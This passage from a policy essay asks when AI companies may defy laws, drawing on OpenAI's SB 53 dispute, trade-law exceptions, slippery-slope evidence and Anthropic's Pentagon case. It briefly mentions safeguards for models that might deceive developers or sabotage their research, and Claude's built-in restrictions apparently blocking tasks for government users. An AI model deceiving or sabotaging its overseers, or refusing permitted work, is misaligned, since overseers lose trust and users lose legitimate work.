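A company can also avoid a rule by interpreting it favourably, without admitting that it is defying it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow, required extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged their research. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place.

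OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI did not think the model had this ability, but conceded that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

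Critics dispute both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the relevant autonomy. The system card contains evidence on each side. The model succeeded in 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated attack scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for the previous version, and US government testers saw it keep making progress over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

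The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the allegation remains unproved. Even if the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI defied the law only if it knew it was not complying. Still, the episode shows how much SB 53 left to the company. OpenAI wrote the rule, said what it had meant, tested whether it applied and concluded that it did not. SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks, so OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by clarifying its framework before the release.

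Later events are mixed evidence about how strictly OpenAI judges itself. After the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, outside critics told Fortune that the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. Its framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and Fortune reports that it paused some work for two weeks. So a company can apply its own rule even when doing so delays its work. But OpenAI did so weeks after a widely reported hack, when many people were watching, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would have decided in private.

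A court may soon examine some of these decisions. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and announced a lawsuit in November (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

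### Safety as a reason against regulation

The developer in the hospital example objects to a safety law on safety grounds. Other companies can make the same kind of argument for worse reasons. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies seek to reduce the burden of regulation through technologies and practices they present as protective. Some of these help companies avoid existing rules. Google, for example, told European officials that privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the EU's AI Act required. Others influence future rules. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the science of testing AI models was too new for California to legislate "too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had also stressed that the science was undeveloped.

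Yew and Judge do not claim that the protective techniques fail, and their paper can't establish anyone's motives because it is a conceptual analysis of what companies have said and done. The science of testing was young in 2024, and Anthropic may have been right about the bill. The companies they describe were also lobbying and avoiding legal obligations, not defying the law. But their examples show that a company can often find a safety argument against a safety rule. Someone reviewing the hospital developer's case should therefore check whether other hospitals have the flaw, and give little weight to how sincere the developer sounds about protecting them.

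### A security exception in trade law

Governments have faced the same problem in their treaties. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests during a war or other emergency in international relations. Read literally, these words might let each state decide for itself when it is exempt.

Ukraine tested them at the World Trade Organization (WTO) after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods that were crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia replied that it had sole discretion to decide what its security required. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, explains how the panel divided up the decision:

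- The panel decides whether there is a war or an emergency, because that is an objective fact.
- The state may define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine.
- The panel checks that the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
- If it could, the state decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia still won, because the panel found that there was an emergency between the two countries and that the restrictions were plausibly connected to it. The United States, which thought that panels should not review such claims, called the report "seriously flawed".

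The ruling shows that an outside body can review an exception without taking over the whole decision, but lenient review may let a self-interested exception through. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds obvious economic motives for Russia's restrictions and questions whether Russia invoked security in good faith. Rulings also need to be enforced. A trade law blog post, *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), predicted that the United States would probably not comply if a panel ruled against the tariffs it had justified on security grounds. Panels did rule against its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022, and the United States said it would not remove them. An AI company would find it much harder to ignore a court in the state where it does business.

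A legislature could write a similar exception into Law B. The developer in the hospital example would have to convince the state office or a judge that other hospitals had the flaw and that withholding the method of attack would plausibly protect them. The developer could then choose which lines of the report to leave out. A developer that merely thought 72 hours was too short would not qualify, because it could not point to an emergency.

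This sort of review works less well for Law A, because no reviewer could settle whether the legislature is wrong about assisted dying. A court could still, without deciding that moral question, strike the law down for violating free speech.

The reviewer also has to be independent of the company. Yew and Judge compare some outside testing of AI models to the work of credit rating agencies, which had an incentive to rate bonds favourably because the banks that issued them paid for the ratings. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays could have the same incentive unless the law protects it from losing the work.

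### Obeying, asking and refusing openly

A company that thinks a law is gravely wrong has at least three alternatives to granting itself an exception. It can obey the law while challenging it in court, ask an independent body for an exception, or refuse openly and accept the penalty.

| Procedure | Who decides | Under Law A | Under Law B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey while suing | A court, before any breach | Users hear the compulsory answer until the court rules | The state receives reports on time until the court rules |
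| Ask for an exception | An independent body, before any breach | The body can check what the law compels, but not who is right about assisted dying | The body can check whether a report would put people in danger |
| Refuse openly and accept the penalty | The company at first, then a court | Users hear both sides, and the state can see the breach | The state may lack information it needs before the court rules |

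Obeying Law B while challenging it in court is usually the right procedure. A developer that files its reports within 72 hours while arguing for a five-day deadline loses some staff time and perhaps has to correct a few early mistakes. The public still gets its early warning, whether or not the developer wins.

Obeying Law A does more harm, mostly to users. But a court may block the law while the case continues, and the company can correct the compulsory answer afterwards if it stays in place for only a few weeks.

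A company that refuses openly still makes the initial decision itself, so it is still partly judging its own case. This problem is limited because the state can respond at once and a court decides what happens to the company. Warren made this point about the marchers. Open refusal works better for Law A than for Law B, where it can deprive a court of the evidence needed to judge the refusal.

### When obedience does irreversible harm

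A later victory in court is sometimes worthless, as when people who wanted to march on Good Friday win permission in June. Justice William Douglas, another dissenter in *Walker*, wrote that if people had to finish their lawsuits before they could protest, the occasion for protesting "will have become history".

Value laws and safety regulations can both cause harm that a later court ruling can't undo. If the amended version of Law B makes a developer publish the method used against a hospital, attackers will still know the method after a court strikes the law down. If a value law makes every chatbot praise the governing party until election day, a ruling the following month can't undo the effect on the vote. Even the original Law A may do lasting harm to a dying patient who has only a few weeks to decide.

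However, disobedience can do irreversible harm too. A developer that withholds a whole report to protect other hospitals might also withhold the warning that would have saved them. The company should therefore compare the irreversible harms of obeying and disobeying, and look for the smallest breach that avoids the worse result.

For the hospital developer, this could work as follows:

1. On the first day, it asks the state office to accept a confidential report and asks a judge for an emergency order. The judge in xAI's Minnesota case ruled on such a request within two days, so a decision before the deadline is possible.
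2. If neither has answered after 72 hours, it publishes everything except the method of attack. It says openly what it has left out and why, and gives the full text to the judge and the state office.
3. It publishes the rest once the hospitals have fixed the flaw, and accepts whatever penalty the court imposes.

The developer is still judging its own case between the second and third steps, but only briefly, about one part of the report, and while other people hold the evidence. It has also gone to court before disobeying, which the Birmingham ministers had not done.

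The hardest case is one where the judge hears the evidence and orders the developer to publish. *Walker* would require the developer to obey while it appealed, and the harm might be done before the appeal succeeded. The developer can ask a higher court to suspend the order at once. If that fails and the developer still refuses, it would be overruling a judge who had considered the danger, so it would need far stronger evidence than it needed when no judge had. A judge can still be badly wrong about a security flaw, and a strict rule of obedience would then expose the other hospitals to harm to protect the authority of the courts.

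A company facing the election law could follow a similar course. It should sue as soon as the law passes, because if it waits until the campaign, it will be to blame for the emergency. If the court has not ruled when the campaign begins, the company could openly instruct its chatbot to decline questions about the governing party's record and refer users to other sources. This would still break the law, but voters would get neither the compulsory praise nor the company's own opinion of the government.

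## Whether permission for one kind of defiance spreads to others

Suppose a library's rules admit guide dogs but clearly exclude all other animals, including pet dogs. Once there are dogs in the reading room, some visitors may pass their pets off as guide dogs, and the staff may tire of asking. The library could then fill up with pets even though the rules still forbid them.

The symmetry objection has a logical version and a causal version. The logical version holds that whatever principle lets a company defy Law A also lets it defy Law B. A sound distinction between the two laws defeats this version. For example, permission to defy only laws that make an AI system assert the state's opinion does not cover refusing to file incident reports. The causal version is a prediction that once people accept defiance of Law A, they will come to accept defiance of Law B, whether or not the principle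 covers it. A distinction helps prevent this only if companies, officials and the public notice it and keep to it.

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make a decision you oppose. He points out that this can happen even where a principled line exists, because other people may not draw the line there. His definition covers only the increase in probability, so if a company would have defied Law B anyway, its defiance does not count against the permission to defy Law A.

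The earlier model's invented figures give a rough idea of how far defiance could spread to safety laws before the permission did more harm than good. In that model, letting a company defy value laws did a net 260 units of good per 1,000 laws, while letting it defy safety laws did a net 500 units of harm. If there were equal numbers of each, the permission would still be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of defiance spreading to safety laws by more than 52 percentage points. If there were ten times as many safety laws, an increase of just over 5 points would cancel the benefit. Real safety rules for AI outnumber value laws, so even a modest risk of spreading matters.

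### How a permission could spread

Volokh describes several mechanisms, and seven of them could apply to AI companies.

| Mechanism | How it could work here |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | After defying Law A, a company has experienced lawyers and money set aside for fines, so defying Law B costs it less. |
| Equal treatment | The attorney general lets one company off over Law A, and a company facing a fine over Law B complains of favouritism. |
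| Administration costs | Officials find it hard to separate forced opinions from risk assessments and start excusing any sincere objection. |
| Changed attitudes | People conclude from the defiance of Law A that companies may follow their consciences, and apply this to Law B. |
| Tolerance of small changes | A company files one report a day late and the next five days late, and no single delay seems worth a fight. |
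| Political power | Refusing Law A attracts subscribers, and the company spends the extra revenue on lobbying against enforcement of Law B. |
| Political momentum | After a company wins a public fight over Law A, legislators expect to lose one over Law B and avoid it. |

Changed attitudes may be the most important of these for a moral norm. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of Volokh's article on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that people often infer from a rule's existence that the reasons for it are sound. What they accept next depends on what they think those reasons are. If people think a company may defy Law A because the law dictates an opinion, they have little reason to accept defiance of Law B, but they have much more if they remember only that the company obeyed its conscience. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* similarly treats slippery slopes in law and policy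 as depending on justifications, since each new step needs one.

If officials found a narrow permission for defiance hard to apply, they might excuse all sincere defiance, but they might equally excuse none. Courts have faced a similar difficulty. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, the Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test so hard to apply.

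Listing mechanisms does not show that any will operate. Volokh gives six ways in which gun registration might lead to gun confiscation, and finds only two fairly plausible. He also thinks slippery slopes would be unlikely if voters and legislators were fully rational, had unlimited time and had simple preferences. They don't meet those conditions, so we need evidence to judge how likely permission is to spread.

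### From immigration sanctuaries to gun sanctuaries

In the 1980s, American churches sheltered refugees from El Salvador and Guatemala who faced deportation. San Francisco and other cities later called themselves sanctuaries and stopped using public resources to help federal immigration enforcement. Gun-rights supporters, who mostly had the opposite politics, then adopted the idea.

Bryan Kibler, the top prosecutor in Effingham County, Illinois, told the Associated Press in 2018, "We're just stealing the language that sanctuary cities use." The Trace's *Second Amendment Sanctuary Movement* (2020) reports that Kibler usually gets the credit for applying the word "sanctuary" to guns, but Salon (2021) attributes the phrase "Second Amendment sanctuary" to the commissioners of Carroll County, Maryland, in 2013.

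The gun sanctuary movement soon outgrew the immigration sanctuary movement it had copied. Stateline's *Gun Rights Counties Vow to Resist New Restrictions* (2019) counted more than 200 counties in nine states that had vowed not to enforce new state gun measures, 132 of which called themselves sanctuaries. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Sanctuary and Local Government Law* (2020) counted over 950 gun sanctuary counties by May 2020, compared with about 130 for immigration. Later counts of gun sanctuary counties reached about 2,000, roughly 63 percent of all American counties.

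It is harder to say how much of this the immigration sanctuaries caused. Fifty-two counties in New York acted in 2013, years before the word "sanctuary" became popular. In Stateline's 2019 count, more than a third of the counties that had vowed not to enforce gun laws did not call themselves sanctuaries. Many counties would probably have resisted the new laws anyway, though a familiar name and a resolution they could copy may have made resistance easier.

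Some of the counties copied the sanctuary name without its legal basis, which is the rule that the federal government may not order local officials to carry out its programmes. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case brought by sheriffs who objected to running background checks on gun buyers. Immigration sanctuaries now rely on it. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld California's limits on helping immigration agents, and in July 2025 a federal judge dismissed a Justice Department suit against Illinois and Chicago over similar policies. A sanctuary city therefore usually defies no law when it declines to help another government enforce one.

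A county that refuses to enforce its state's gun laws does not have this protection, because it gets its powers from the state. In 2023 the Oregon Court of Appeals struck down a Columbia County ordinance that barred local officials from enforcing most gun laws. The following year the Eighth Circuit struck down a Missouri statute that declared some federal gun laws invalid. The court accepted that Missouri could refuse to help enforce federal law, but not that it could invalidate that law.

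The causal version predicts this kind of spreading. Declining to help is different in principle from disobeying, but some of the people who borrowed the word "sanctuary" went on to disobey. An AI company that turns down a government contract is much like a sanctuary city, whereas one that ignores Law A is closer to Columbia County.

But the gun movement's resolutions spread much faster than actual defiance. Su found in *The Rise of Second Amendment Sanctuaries* that more than 400 local governments had passed such resolutions within a year, but that only some of these ruled out using public money or staff to enforce gun laws. Stateline found in 2019 that no county leaders had yet acted on their promises, for instance by defying a court order to take guns from a dangerous person.

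### Free speech claims by businesses

Businesses have also extended the legal protection for commercial speech well beyond its original use. In *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, mainly because consumers had an interest in knowing them. In *Central Hudson* (1980), it set out a general test for restrictions on commercial speech. xAI's lawsuits have involved this test, a form of intermediate scrutiny.

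In *Corporate Speech & the First Amendment*, Coates (2015) compared Supreme Court decisions on speech, press and assembly from before and after *Virginia Pharmacy*, using 423 decisions since 1946.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases involving a business | 26% | 34% |
| Cases per year involving a business | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Cases per year involving an individual | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Success rate of businesses | 20% | 55% |
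| Success rate of individuals | 41% | 55% |

Before 1976, only companies that sold expression, such as newspapers and film distributors, had persuaded the Court to strike down a law on free speech grounds. Afterwards, other kinds of companies began to win too, including pharmacies that challenged limits on promoting the drugs they mixed.

Coates then counted the federal appeals court decisions that cited *Central Hudson*, which rose from 50 in 1980–84 to 79 in 2010–14. Any landmark decision might attract new claims for a while, so he compared *Central Hudson* with two others, *Mapp v. Ohio* on illegally obtained evidence and *Roe v. Wade* on abortion. Citations of both fell after an initial burst, while citations of *Central Hudson* kept growing.

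In one of Volokh's slippery-slope mechanisms, judges may adopt the reasoning of earlier decisions even when those decisions do not bind them, because they are often reluctant to rely on their own moral or practical judgment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*). A ruling that protected shoppers who wanted to compare prices could then become a reason to protect companies from regulators.

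Coates strongly criticizes the trend, which he calls a corporate takeover of the First Amendment. His data also have limits. The Supreme Court chooses most of its cases, and litigants tend to settle when the result is predictable, which pushes success rates towards 50 percent. Citations do not show who won, but Coates read the appeals court decisions from 2014 and found that businesses had won five of the ten that involved them. Regulation of business also expanded in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so companies had more rules to challenge.

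In *We the Corporations* (2018), Adam Winkler, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows that corporations have sought constitutional rights in the Supreme Court since 1809, often using protections meant for other people. The Fourteenth Amendment was supposed to secure equal rights for people freed from slavery. Between 1868 and 1912, Winkler reports, the Court decided 28 cases under it about the rights of African Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations. *Virginia Pharmacy* fits a similar pattern, since a consumer group brought the case.

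Businesses have challenged more kinds of regulation on free speech grounds than they have defeated. The Constitutional Accountability Center lists challenges to rules as varied as limits on mining prescription data and Seattle's minimum wage. The Supreme Court accepted the challenge to the data limits in 2011, but the Ninth Circuit rejected the one to the minimum wage in 2015.

### California's design code for children

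One of these challenges concerns a law rather like Law B. California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code in 2022 to protect children online. It required businesses to write reports assessing the risks their services posed to children and to plan how to reduce them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued in December 2022, before the law took effect.

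In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept the reporting duty blocked because it probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice welcomed this as a ruling against making companies act as censors for the state. A doctrine that began with drug prices thus applied to a safety law's requirement that companies write risk assessments. Law B is only partly similar, however. California wanted companies to judge whether children might see harmful material, which is a judgment about other people's speech, while a developer describing how it tests a model for help with nerve agents is not judging anyone else's speech.

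The spread then slowed when the Ninth Circuit, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), reversed much of a district judge's March 2025 order blocking the whole code. To have a law blocked in all its applications, a challenger must show what the law covers and how much of that coverage is unconstitutional, and NetChoice had not done so. The court lifted the block on a duty to estimate users' ages but kept blocking four limits on using children's data and a ban on manipulative design.

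Five of the six disputed provisions remain blocked, which is why NetChoice called the ruling a major victory. The court blocked those five because their wording was too vague, not because they compelled speech. A legislature can fix vague wording much more easily than it can get around a constitutional right to stay silent.

The case went back to the district court and was still there in mid-May 2026, according to *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson had filed a brief supporting the code. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California agreed to pause enforcement during an earlier round of the case, so the code may stay unenforced for some time.

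Other recent challenges have gone worse for the industry. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected most of a challenge to a California law on addictive social media feeds for minors. In August 2026 a judge again refused to block that law, reasoning that a personalised feed reflects the user's own interests and is not protected speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio over a similar law, a decision that Mike Masnick of Techdirt attributes to moral panic. These rulings suggest that courts can start to limit a right they have extended for decades.

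### Religious exemptions after *Hobby Lobby*

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let a chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to pay for insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The Court relied on the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which Congress had passed in response to *Smith*. Critics predicted that companies and individuals would soon use the Act to escape all kinds of laws.

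In *Sex, Drugs, and Eagle Feathers*, Goodrich and Busick (2018) tested the prediction in the Tenth Circuit, where Hobby Lobby's case began. They searched about 10,000 decisions from February 2012 to February 2017 and found 118 with a live religious liberty claim. Half of those came from prisoners or asylum seekers. The other 59 made up 0.6 percent of the courts' decisions, and 23 of them involved the Act or a state version of it. Goodrich and Busick then compared these 23 cases with those from the previous five years.

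| Subject of the claim | 2007–2012 | 2012–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Contraception rule | 0 | 18 |
| Native American practices, mostly use of eagle feathers | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs | 3 | 1 |
| Other | 0 | 1 |

Claims nearly tripled, but the contraception rule accounts for the whole increase, since other claims fell from eight to five. The contraception claims succeeded in 10 of 18 decisions and the other claims in only 2 of 13, and a higher court later reversed one of those two.

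The study is weaker evidence about the effect of *Hobby Lobby* than it first appears. Its second period starts more than two years before the ruling, so some of the contraception cases came before it. The study covers one region and leaves out unpublished district court decisions. It also misses disputes about bakers and florists who refused to serve same-sex weddings, because those mostly went to state courts. Goodrich was one of Hobby Lobby's lawyers, which is a reason to look for other studies, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

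*Empirical Analysis of Religious Freedom Restoration Act Cases* (Abrams 2019) covers federal district courts nationwide from the day of the *Hobby Lobby* ruling. Of 572 decisions that mentioned the Act, only 115 decided a claim under it on the merits. Claimants won 43.5 percent of those 115, and prisoners brought 41 percent. The paper also reports a national count by Stephanie Barclay and Mark Rienzi, in which the government won 50 of 101 cases, with about the same success rate before and after the ruling.

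Abrams nonetheless disagrees with part of the reassuring account. Using a statistical model, she found that, other things being equal, Christian claimants were more likely to win and those with secular beliefs were less likely to. This concerns who benefits from exemptions, and is compatible with the number of claims staying small.

*Responsible Religious Freedom Factual Scrutiny in Free Exercise Doctrine* covers a longer period than the counts and agrees with them. It draws on 750 state cases over fifty years and concludes that closer scrutiny of the government's reasons did not produce exemptions that stopped the government from functioning.

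Still, a small number of claims can include important ones. In 2022 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the Act excused a company from paying for insurance that covered drugs to prevent HIV. The ruling directly extended *Hobby Lobby* to a public health measure, after Goodrich and Busick had reported that no similar cases had appeared. So the exemption did spread, though mostly to closely related rules about health insurance.

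### What court cases can show about defiance

The three bodies of evidence don't support a general rule that permissions spread. Businesses greatly expanded their speech rights over several decades. Religious exemptions stayed fairly narrow, at least by the available counts. Gun sanctuaries spread very widely as declarations but less in practice.

The difference between speech and religion may come partly from who can make a claim. A claimant under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act needs a sincere religious belief that the law substantially burdens, and few companies have one. But almost every company advertises, labels its products or files reports, so nearly any company can argue that a rule affects its speech. A permission to defy laws that offend a company's conscience would be closer to the speech cases, because any company can say it has a conscience. Companies could use the permission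 far less often if it covered only laws that make a chatbot assert the state's opinion.

Judges also limited both kinds of claim by demanding evidence from NetChoice and rejecting most religious claims unrelated to contraception. But a company that defies a law on its own authority does not have to persuade anyone first. Court records may therefore understate how far a permission for defiance would spread, and they would not include secret defiance.

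In other ways, lawsuits may overstate how readily defiance would spread. A court ruling gives the next litigant a precedent, while a company that defies Law A gives its rivals only an example. A company can also bring a weak lawsuit without breaking any law, whereas defiance exposes it to penalties. Those penalties are a modest deterrent when the first fine is at most $1 million, and they would deter even less under Murray's plan to reimburse the fines.

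The gun sanctuaries are better evidence here, because nobody had to approve a county's declaration in advance. They suggest that people may quickly borrow the name of an accepted form of resistance and drop the condition that made it acceptable. If so, companies that wanted to avoid Law B would probably describe their refusal in whatever terms the public had accepted for Law A. Supporters of a narrow permission could reduce this risk by stating its reason briefly, excluding disclosure duties by name, and expecting a company that could get a court ruling in time to seek one before disobeying.

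## The charge of inconsistency in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 critics used an argument much like the symmetry objection against the AI company Anthropic and its supporters. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

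The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" do so. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes meant to protect government computer systems from sabotage and manipulation.

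Anthropic had lawfully refused a contract term rather than defied a law. No statute required it to sell Claude for either purpose, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The charge

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has called for government oversight of frontier AI for years, collects and answers the main criticisms. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that "every single person" who had been "in favor of government control of AI" now opposed it. His argument reverses the symmetry objection, which holds that people who let companies resist the state over values must also let them resist it over safety. Andreessen concludes that people who want the state to control AI, often for the sake of safety, must accept its control over how the military uses AI.

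The charge would also apply to anyone who had opposed state safety laws as government interference and then backed the Pentagon, since they would have reversed their position just as completely. Either both groups are inconsistent, or "government control of AI" is too broad a description of what they disagree about.

Palmer Luckey, founder of the military contractor Anduril, asked, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argued that even a term forbidding the military to target innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. A supplier that insists on such a term gets a say in those decisions. Hegseth made the same complaint about "unelected tech executives", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that AI companies are not elected. But Wiblin lists OpenAI among those who wanted the designation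 overturned, so one can accept the point about elections and still reject what the Pentagon did.

### Fire chiefs and mayors

Wiblin replies to Andreessen that people care about how a government uses a power, as well as whether it has it. He might support a law that lets a city's fire chief close streets for public safety. If the chief then closed streets arbitrarily and demanded bribes from people who wanted to pass, Wiblin could object without hypocrisy.

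The principle in this example is that officials may use a power only for the purpose that justified giving it to them. A resident can recognise the abuse without an opinion on which streets should close, and she would have to condemn it even if the bribes went to a cause she liked. Likewise, Hegseth could use a power meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems for that purpose, but not to punish a supplier for bargaining hard. A company could object to a safety law on this ground only if officials were using it for something other than safety, such as harassing a critic. Believing that Law B's 72-hour deadline is too short would not be enough.

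Wiblin's other example involves a power that is used badly but not abused. He supposes that cities should make zoning decisions, but that the current mayor is blocking all new housing, which Wiblin considers harmful. He says that people may weigh the best process against the best outcome, and that reasonable people can disagree about which should win, but he gives no rule for deciding. If one builder relied on this reasoning to put up flats without a permit, another could rely on it to put up a factory beside a school, which is the problem raised by the symmetry objection.

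However, Wiblin uses the zoning example to defend an opinion, not a breach of the law. A resident who wants cities to control zoning can campaign against the mayor without needing a general principle that permits it. Supporters of safety regulation can likewise praise one part of SB 53 and criticise another. Judging case by case becomes a problem when people exempt themselves from laws they consider bad. Wiblin's reply therefore succeeds against Andreessen, who was complaining about what people support, but it does not establish when a company may disobey the law.

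### The freedom to turn down work

Wiblin defends Anthropic's conduct by arguing that people in a democracy can refuse to work on projects they oppose without facing crushing government retaliation. Some of the Pentagon's supporters accept at least part of this. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticises the California decision but grants that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business".

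The freedom to turn down a contract also extends to companies that object to safety requirements, and this does no harm. A company that thought safety testing was a waste of time could turn down a government contract that required it. The company would lose the sale, and the government could buy from another supplier.

A freedom to refuse work one opposes makes more sense as a freedom to stay out of other people's projects, because taken literally it would also excuse a company from writing incident reports. Law B imposes its reporting duty only on developers that choose to build large models, and a developer that refuses to report can stop building them. But Law A leaves a similar way out, because a company that won't give the legislature's answer on assisted dying can withdraw its chatbot. So the principle that best supports Anthropic's refusal is an argument against forcing anyone to become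 a supplier, and it doesn't permit companies to defy value laws.

Luckey could reply that a company selling on its own conditions has not stayed out of the project. Some evidence supports this. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the military it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive might then have had to decide in the middle of an operation whether to grant one. But Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

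Wiblin concedes that this worry could reasonably justify ending the contract and finding a simpler supplier. This answers most of Luckey's argument, because a government that can buy elsewhere keeps control of its military. The answer would be weaker if only one company had a good enough model, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their tools as to say that the military should use them however it wants. This is a poor argument for his purpose, because polls don't make law and a company could just as easily cite one against an unpopular safety rule. He could have made a better democratic argument by pointing out that the demand came from the Pentagon and not from an act of Congress. The Pentagon first made the demand in contract talks,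 and in January 2026 Hegseth extended it to all the department's AI contracts by memorandum. Hegseth answers to an elected president, but Anthropic did not overrule a legislature's vote by refusing his terms, whereas a company that defied Law A or Law B would.

### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because the statutes assign challenges to different courts. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that one designation and the wider bans on federal agencies and military contractors were unlawful. She noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its own AI vendor. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

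| | California federal court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
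| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it before acting | Giving it afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Designation upheld |

The courts split largely because they applied different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute, but held that the broader one "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that even the broader statute required deliberate subversion and deception, and did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

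The courts also interpreted the same events differently. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's free speech argument. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a $200 million contract in July 2025 and moved against it only when negotiations failed. The majority concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin pointed out that the contract limits had been in place for two years without any objection on security grounds, and that the Pentagon moved against Anthropic only after the disagreement became public.

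The dates alone can't settle this, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. Lin had other evidence too. In its memorandum justifying the designation, the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. This is good evidence that the publicity mattered to the Pentagon, but it does not prove that the Pentagon would have tolerated a quiet refusal.

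The government's lawyers also argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral judgments. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do this, and neither side disputed that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

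Whether or not this worry is justified here, it is relevant to any norm about defiance. If companies claimed a right to secretly disobey the state when their consciences required it, a government would have good reason to suspect every model it bought. The government would have less reason for suspicion under a norm that permitted only open refusal, and Anthropic's refusal was very open.

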